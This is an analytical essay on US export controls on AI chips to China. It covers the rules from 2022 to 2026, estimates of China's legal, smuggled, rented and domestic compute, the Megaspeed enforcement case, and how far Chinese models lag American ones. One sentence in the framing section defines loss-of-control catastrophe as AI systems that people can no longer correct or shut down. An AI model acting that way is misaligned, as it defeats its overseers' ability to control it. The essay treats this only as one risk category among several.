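# Whether AI Chip Export Controls on China Raise or Lower Global Catastrophic Risk

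## What are the AI chip export controls, and how could they affect catastrophic risk?

The AI chip export controls are United States rules that restrict the sale to China of the chips used to train and run advanced AI, and of the machines and software used to make those chips. To ship a listed item, an exporter must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS has mostly started from a presumption that it will refuse licences for the best chips. The first rules came out in October 2022, and the government has since tightened, loosened and retightened them.

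Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or permanently disempowers a large share of humanity. People who worry about this risk disagree about whether the controls raise or lower it. Some think keeping chips from China slows the spread of dangerous capabilities and gives the leading developers room to be cautious. Others think the controls intensify a race, erode trust that a later agreement will need, and push China to build chips that no agreement can govern. All of these effects could be real at once, so the net effect on risk depends largely on their sizes.

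### Who makes AI chips

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this a few steps at a time. A graphics processor, a chip first designed to draw images for video games, does thousands of the multiplications at once, and AI developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres. Running the finished model takes similar hardware. People in the field call this processing power *compute*. Chips appeal to governments as a target for controls largely because they are physical objects that someone has to carry across a border, unlike ideas or algorithms.

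*Taking on the World's Factory*, from the think tank FAS, divides the chip industry into design, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. For AI chips, a handful of companies dominate the most important steps. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the AI chips sold outside China but has them made by other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon using lithography machines, which print with light. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is their only commercial supplier. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

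When so few companies control a step in a supply chain, that step is called a *chokepoint*, because they can cut off everyone else's access to it. Most of the companies just named are not American, but they are still subject to American rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools or software can fall under American export law, wherever the buyer is.

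### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS released the first rules on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022), a post by Stephen Clare on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk, summarises the rules with help from Gregory Allen, an analyst at a Washington think tank. Allen counted four chokepoints. The rules cut China off from chips above a performance threshold, the software used to design them, the machines that make them, and the components Chinese companies would need to build their own machines. They also barred American citizens from repairing or maintaining advanced equipment in China. Earlier restrictions had applied only to China's military. Allen thought they had failed because the Chinese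 state deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian organisations, so American officials could not tell which kind of buyer they were dealing with.

Nvidia soon designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the performance threshold. The 2023 revision, which took effect on 17 November, changed the limits and extended the controls to Chinese companies abroad. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips even when it operates in a third country, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

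The most ambitious rule was never enforced. On 15 January 2025, the Biden administration, in its last days, published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. It also added a control on the weights of some closed AI models (the weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run it). This was the only part of the regime that dealt with AI models themselves instead of hardware. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only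 in November 2026.

US policy on individual chips changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had cut down to meet the 2023 limits, and sales stopped. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

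BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect from 15 January 2026, turned the H200 announcement into law. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200. BIS measures that level mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, and the ceiling is 21,000. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The 25% comes from a separate tariff on imports of such chips, which the government announced the day before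 the rule took effect. The law firm Pillsbury says the two measures fit together, because a chip from Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go on to China, and the tariff can be collected when it enters.

For most of 2026, therefore, a Chinese company could apply for H200s in China with some chance of success, but if it wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS's default was to refuse. It generally needed no licence to rent chips in someone else's Malaysian data centre. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

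BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published and effective on 19 November 2026, closes much of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a Chinese company. A data centre's owner also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across linked sites, or about 760 H200s. That is small compared with the clusters leading developers use to train their models. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see next, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of buyers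 passing them on, though companies with an American parent can avoid this requirement if the exporter files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule will have little visible effect before 2027.

### What officials wanted

Officials have justified the controls on fairly traditional national security grounds. The 2023 revision targeted chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2026, BIS wrote of keeping America's technological superiority. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) also lists profit from sales to China as one purpose of that month's changes. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as protection for "America's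 lead in the AI race" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Some of the dangers that officials name do overlap with catastrophe. In the November rule BIS warned that advanced AI could help an adversary develop more effective weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. But AI systems that escape human control do not figure in that list. (The rule does speak of "Super Intelligence" throughout. An executive order had replaced the words "artificial intelligence" with it in official use, and the change of name tells us nothing about what worried the drafters.)

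Readers questioned the motive for the controls from the start. Allen had taken the 2022 rules as a sign that the Biden administration believed the hype about AI's transformative potential. In the comments under Clare's post, Charles He thought it very unlikely that officials meant "transformative" in the sense used by people worried about AI catastrophe, and later events mostly support that view. If the controls lower catastrophic risk, they do so as a by-product, and an administration may trade them away for revenue or a better relationship with Beijing without considering the effect on that risk.

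### What could go wrong, and by which routes

Export controls could affect the risk of four kinds of catastrophe. In a *loss of control*, AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. A *great-power war* mainly means a war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. It would be most likely to start in Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. In an *irreversible seizure of power*, a government, a company or a small group uses AI to gain power that no one can later challenge. A single policy can make one of these catastrophes less likely and another more likely. For example, keeping the strongest AI in fewer hands might hinder misuse but also help whoever holds it to seize power.

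The controls could change these chances along seven routes:

- Chinese developers have less compute, and so build weaker models or build them later.
- Dangerous capabilities spread more slowly from the first developer to others, a process known as diffusion.
- Fewer developers reach the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence.
- Racing gets worse or better, that is, developers on either side cut more or fewer corners for fear that a rival gets there first.
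- Negotiators lose trust that they need for a safety agreement, or gain leverage to obtain one.
- China replaces imported chips and machines with its own (indigenisation), and foreign governments lose their hold on its supply.
- War becomes more or less likely.

Clare raised three groups of questions about the controls on 14 October 2022, a week after BIS released the first rules. The first was about when, if ever, China would catch up in AI capabilities. Clare did not know whether the delay to Chinese AI would be measured "in years or decades", and saw that in the long run the controls might produce a powerful Chinese industry wholly separate from the American one. The second was about war. Trade ties may restrain two countries because a break would hurt both, so cutting the ties in advance could leave each side with less to lose by fighting. But if the dangerous moment is when a rising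 power overtakes the leading one, delaying that moment could also delay war. Clare did not know which effect would be larger, and added that if conflict did become more likely, the policy's effect on existential risk as a whole would still be unclear. The third was about cooperation on other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, which a dispute over chips might harm.

Commenters filled in most of what Clare had left out. A user called aogara guessed that the rules would slow Chinese AI by a few years, but saw a drawback in that once China no longer relied on American chips, the United States could not use them "as leverage to force safety standards". Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes for a Chinese university, expected the rules to convince Beijing that it was in an arms race and should invest accordingly. Thomas Kwa replied to a sceptic that the number of developers,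 and how careful and competent they are, surely affects whether anyone keeps AI under control. Commenters also disagreed about which developers are careful. Aogara preferred that OpenAI and DeepMind reach human-level AI first, since both professed concern about existential risk. Another user, ofer, asked for evidence that the Chinese government cares less about such risks than the American one, and quoted a Beijing research institute's 2019 principles, which called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". If the Chinese government cares no less, slowing China down loses much of its value as a safety measure, even if it works perfectly.

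### Compared with what?

Saying that the controls "raise" or "lower" risk means comparing them with an alternative, but people often don't specify which one. At least three alternatives are worth distinguishing.

One is a world with *no controls*, in which Nvidia and ASML had kept selling to China after 2022 under their own governments' older rules. Another is the world of *leaky controls* that existed from 2022 to 2026, when Chinese companies lost much of their access to the best chips but could still get some compute through smuggling, weaker chips that the rules permitted, rented data centres and, by the end, licensed H200s. The last is a world of *strict enforcement*, with no licensed sales of strong chips, no large-scale renting, few smuggled chips, and allies who apply the same limits to chipmaking machines. This world has not existed yet. The November 2026 rule is a step towards it,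 but BIS will judge applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, so some could still be approved.

Two analysts can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the controls make the world safer, because they are making different comparisons. One might say the controls have made the world more dangerous because they angered Beijing and still let Chinese developers rent the chips they needed. That analyst is comparing leaky controls with no controls. Another might say the controls make the world safer, meaning that they would if the government closed the gaps, which compares strict enforcement with leaky controls.

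Risk may not rise or fall steadily as the controls tighten. Announcing controls may be enough to sour relations and push China to build its own chip industry, while only effective controls slow its AI development. In that case, weakly enforced controls would be worse than either strict controls or none, and the same evidence would support both abolishing the controls and enforcing them. Weakly enforced controls could instead be better than either extreme if access to some foreign chips weakens China's motive to make its own, and if the most severe reactions, up to a crisis over Taiwan, come only when the supply stops.

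A world that never had controls is a baseline for judging the 2022 decision, but governments can no longer choose it. If the United States lifted every restriction tomorrow, Chinese planners would still remember that it had cut them off once and could do so again, and the factories they have funded since would still exist.

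## How much computing power do the controls keep from Chinese developers?

Chinese developers get computing power from five sources: foreign chips they bought legally, stronger chips that Washington has licensed since December 2025, smuggled chips, chips they rent abroad, and chips made in China. No government or company publishes a full count, so analysts estimate the total from company accounts, indictments, news reports and trade statistics, with wide error ranges.

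To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the rules have always barred from China. The unit is crude because it ignores memory. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it moves data in and out of memory so fast that it may be better than the H100 at running a finished model. H100-equivalents are therefore a better measure of capacity for training models than for running them.

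### The five sources

Aqib Zakaria made the most complete public count in spring 2026, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* He estimated that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a somewhat higher estimate for smuggled chips than Zakaria's, and Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates how many licensed H200s have arrived.

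| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally, 2020 to 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts (ChinaTalk) |
| Licensed H200s since December 2025 | about 40,000 | not given | Analyst's estimate (Grunewald) |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Indictments and news reports (Epoch AI) |
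| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known projects, scaled up (ChinaTalk) |
| Chips made in China | 900,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Makers' shipments (ChinaTalk) |

Most of the chips that Chinese customers bought legally were ones Nvidia had designed to fit the rules. In the year before the October 2023 revision, they bought about 116,000 H800s, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and differed mainly in exchanging data with other chips more slowly. After the revision, they bought about 1.5 million H20s.

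Licensed sales have added little to China's computing power so far. In March the Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of those China could manufacture that year. By November only about 40,000 had entered the country. Chinese policy is probably part of the reason, and so part of the cause of the country's shortage of computing power. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip.

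By Zakaria's figures, Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total. Its chips may not reach their advertised speed in practice. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it won't have enough high-bandwidth memory.

Rented chips are the largest source and the hardest to count. Zakaria listed known projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He gave each project a range, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and drew random values from the ranges 200,000 times. He doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training, which seems right because the chips mostly exchange data with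 each other, inside one site, during training. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, worked from demand, estimating how much compute China's AI industry would need for the work it does. Corvino worked separately from Zakaria and also reached about 2.8 million, but admitted to a lot of guesswork. The total has probably grown since. In October the Institute for Progress put it at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report. Rented chips would supply 2.8 million of the 2027 total, up from 1 million this year. The forecast came out a few weeks before the November rule on remote access, which is aimed at this growth in rentals.

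### How many restricted chips reached China

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

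Epoch AI added a second method, based on every public allegation of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. Together, the allegations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this figure because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators and reporters catch about a quarter of all smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000. An updated version of the dealer method gave 700,000, and combining the two methods gave 660,000.

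The weak point is the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its plausible range is 10% to 80%, and the two ends imply very different totals. The rough agreement among published estimates offers little reassurance because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their dealer model.

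The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, excluding the H20 and other chips designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. Including the power used by each chip's share of the server and cooling would lower that number.

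SemiAnalysis's full model is available only to paying customers, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents some of the evidence. Chinese customs records where a server was made, while Taiwanese customs records where it is going next. China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there, so many must arrive through third countries. Many of these could be ordinary, unrestricted servers. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

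In Epoch AI's list of cases, $2.5 billion of servers equals about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $11 billion in one year would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a smaller discrepancy in the same direction. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling probably grew in 2026, but estimates of how much depend on data that outsiders cannot check.

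### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and it rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Renting was generally legal. American officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China.

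Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, but Grunewald reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies any smuggling, and Nvidia says the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia also says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports large imports after that.

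Even if all 50,000 missing chips went to China, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of Zakaria's total. Two people who know one of Megaspeed's executives told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the 240,000 figure is right, a single network moved more chips than Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for all of 2024.

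The case also gives some idea of how much BIS can do. It began investigating in 2024, and officials made an in-person check in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They relied on Nvidia, the seller, to count the chips. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department also delayed for months before putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. It added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on 23 November 2026, after Megaspeed had become a public scandal. American officials suspect the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, but Beijing's embassy calls the accusations groundless.

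Two years is a long time when a new generation of chips comes out about once a year. BIS has few people for this work. In 2025, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Prosecutors have brought some large cases, including one in March 2026 over $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, but they bring charges long after the chips are gone.

BIS has far more power over sellers than over smugglers. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues add that banks suspended loans for related data centres. A credible threat to a few large companies seems to have done more in two weeks than two years of BIS inspections, though nobody knows yet how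 long the effect will last.

### What stricter enforcement would change

Rhodium Group estimated how much difference future policy could make. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach, and Chinese companies may keep renting American chips, but through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. Each scenario has one version in which Chinese chip production grows slowly and one in which it grows fast.

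| US compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese production | 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement widens the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The effect is this fast because rented and smuggled chips make up almost half of Chinese compute, by Grunewald's estimate, and Chinese factories cannot replace them within a year. Rented chips are easier to remove than smuggled ones, because a data centre's owner can end a rental, while a smuggled chip stays in China for as long as it works.

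If American compute is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 40% less compute in 2027 than the transactional approach. By 2030 the reduction is about 70% if Chinese production grows slowly and 40% if it grows fast. Domestic production matters more under strict enforcement because Chinese firms have little foreign supply to make up for shortfalls.

The gap in 2030 is 5 times both under strict enforcement with fast Chinese production and under the transactional approach with slow production. If strict enforcement causes Chinese production to speed up from the slow pace to the fast one, the United States would therefore have no larger lead in 2030 than under the transactional approach, though its lead would be larger before then. If Chinese production grows at the same pace regardless of US policy, strict enforcement still widens the gap in 2030.

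Rhodium Group thinks the government will most likely commit to neither policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and alliances in the White House keep changing. It also argues that both policies require closing off smuggling and unregulated renting first, so even the lenient scenario is stricter in that respect than policy was from 2022 to 2026.

### Is there really a shortage?

Chinese AI executives say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI developer DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. This difference in how labs use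 their compute may help explain why the Institute for Progress puts the American lead in compute for training at about 16 times, well above most estimates of the overall gap.

Executives have reasons to exaggerate the shortage, which gives them an excuse for weaker models and an argument when they ask Beijing for permission to import chips. But their companies also act as if chips were scarce. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In early November, Chinese firms hurried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot now can't find enough compute to spend their money on, as The Information's Asia bureau chief explains in Leong's *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China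 Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (2026).

Sceptics reply that the controls have too many gaps to matter. Zakaria, who does not oppose controls, thought that renting left the restrictions on the most advanced chips in Southeast Asia "impotent". Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that data centres full of American chips also run Chinese models for customers around the world, so a Chinese developer can reach those customers without owning the hardware. This is a good reason to doubt that the controls stop Chinese models from spreading, but it is weaker evidence about training, which requires a developer to control a great many chips for weeks or months.

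Patel and colleagues accept that Chinese labs rent American chips and think Washington should mostly let them, because it can monitor their use and cut them off almost instantly. But Washington has not been monitoring closely. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August BIS was still working out the extent of the rentals.

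### Controls or spending?

American companies would have more compute than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they spend far more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, an average of about nine times Alibaba's annual figure for each company.

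The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026, depending on how one rates Nvidia's newest models. It estimated that unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. In a separate analysis, the institute calculated that selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer chip, would reduce a 31-fold advantage to less than fourfold. These figures cover one year's chips, while Rhodium Group's cover all installed chips. The lowest figures also assume enormous purchases by Chinese companies, which looks doubtful given their planned spending.

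These estimates are rough because no one has directly measured how much of the gap in computing power comes from the controls and how much from American spending. Without controls, the United States would probably have three to five times as much compute as China, which matches the result of Rhodium Group's lenient scenario and falls within the institute's range for free sales of the H200. It actually has about six or seven times as much. The leaky controls of 2022 to 2026 have therefore perhaps multiplied the gap by one and a half to two, and American spending accounts for more of the gap than the controls do. Under strict enforcement, the gap would reach 12 times in 2027, and the controls would then account for at least as much of it as spending.

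This division probably understates the controls' effect somewhat, because they also hold down Chinese spending. Alibaba has little reason to budget for chips it cannot buy, and a company short of chips turns away customers whose fees would have paid for more. Money is also becoming less of a constraint. When Chinese developers were short of both money and chips, lifting the controls would have helped them only as far as their budgets allowed, but DeepSeek and Moonshot could now buy more chips if anyone were allowed to sell them.

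## Does less computing power keep Chinese AI models behind?

By most careful measurements, the best Chinese models in 2026 have been about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have done this with about a sixth or a seventh as much computing power. One explanation is that chips matter less than supporters of the controls believe. Another is that Chinese developers make up for missing chips with ideas and data from American labs, which those labs could make harder to get.

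### How far behind are they?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, matched the estimated capability of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI 2026). CAISI scored models like students sitting an exam, estimating a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI based these estimates on the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

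V4 was level with models only two months old, according to DeepSeek's published results. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's newest model scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's model scored 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably better evidence.

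CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a stronger model, released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared Chinese and American models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI uses a similar exam-style method to combine many public tests into one index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), applied that index and a rival one from Artificial Analysis to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July.

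| Source | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best model at each date since 2023 | Overall | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| scaling01, with Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | Overall | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
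| scaling01, with Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3 | Mostly coding and agent tasks | 1.5 months |

The lowest figure is the least reliable. At the time, more than half of the Artificial Analysis index came from agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can easily train for. In late October the company revised the index, adding harder research and engineering tasks and more private tests. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), reports that a Kimi model then fell sharply from fourth in the world. In early December the best Chinese model was twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Much of that drop came from the change of test, so it is poor evidence that Chinese labs slowed down in the autumn. CAISI has not published a newer overall estimate that could settle the matter. The newest Chinese model on the publications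 list of its parent agency, NIST, is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, which CAISI tested for hacking ability.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cited 2.7% from Stanford's annual AI Index, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited 6% from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These are differences in test scores. When every strong model scores above 90%, many months of progress may add only a few points, so a 3% gap is a poor guide to how many months separate the models.

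All the lags in the table run from one public release to another, so they probably understate the gap between the best models inside the labs. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, by 24 February, but the company did not announce it until 7 April.

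The lags also measure only how long ago an American lab had a model as good as today's Chinese one. For future models, Scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview overall about 9 to 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Chinese labs came close sooner on hacking. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But only a month later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could.

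### What a compute gap is worth in months

A developer with less compute can reach the same level later, once better algorithms have reduced the compute needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so training an equally good model a year later takes about a sixth of the compute.

Suppose the leader has *g* times as much compute as the follower, and both use the same algorithms. If what each can do with its hardware grows by a factor of *r* a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where *r* to the power *t* equals *g*. The lag is therefore:

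*t* = ln *g* / ln *r*

With better algorithms alone, *r* is 6. If each side's hardware also grows fourfold a year, *r* is 24.

| Compute gap | Lag with better algorithms only | Lag if hardware also grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 6 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 12 times | 17 months | 9 months |
| 16 times | 19 months | 10 months |

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of the gap in computing power adds the same amount of time. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement in 2027 to widen the gap from 6 times to 12 times, which would add two and a half to five months. If the leaky controls of 2022 to 2026 multiplied the gap by one and a half to two, they delayed Chinese models by between six weeks and five months. These delays are short given how much the policy harms diplomatic relations, though a few months could matter a great deal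 if they came at the right moment.

The formula assumes that both sides get every new algorithm at the same time, so the true lag is longer if American labs keep their methods secret. It also assumes that a single developer uses all of a country's compute for training. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American ones, and the Chinese developers have to share a smaller supply of compute. The bottom row of the table uses the Institute for Progress's estimate of the gap in training compute, which is probably closer to what a leading lab faces.

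The assumption of equal growth is also doubtful, since the controls are meant to slow the growth of Chinese hardware. If that hardware only doubled each year, a follower with a sixth of the compute would need nearly nine months to reach today's frontier, instead of seven. This is one reason forward-looking lags can be longer than backward-looking ones. The formula also doesn't account for how many copies of a model each side can run, and a country that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model is more powerful.

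### What closes the gap

The measured lag of four to eight months is shorter than the 10 to 19 months that the formula gives for a 16-fold gap in training compute. The estimates are too rough for the exact difference to be reliable, but something besides their own hardware seems to be helping Chinese developers.

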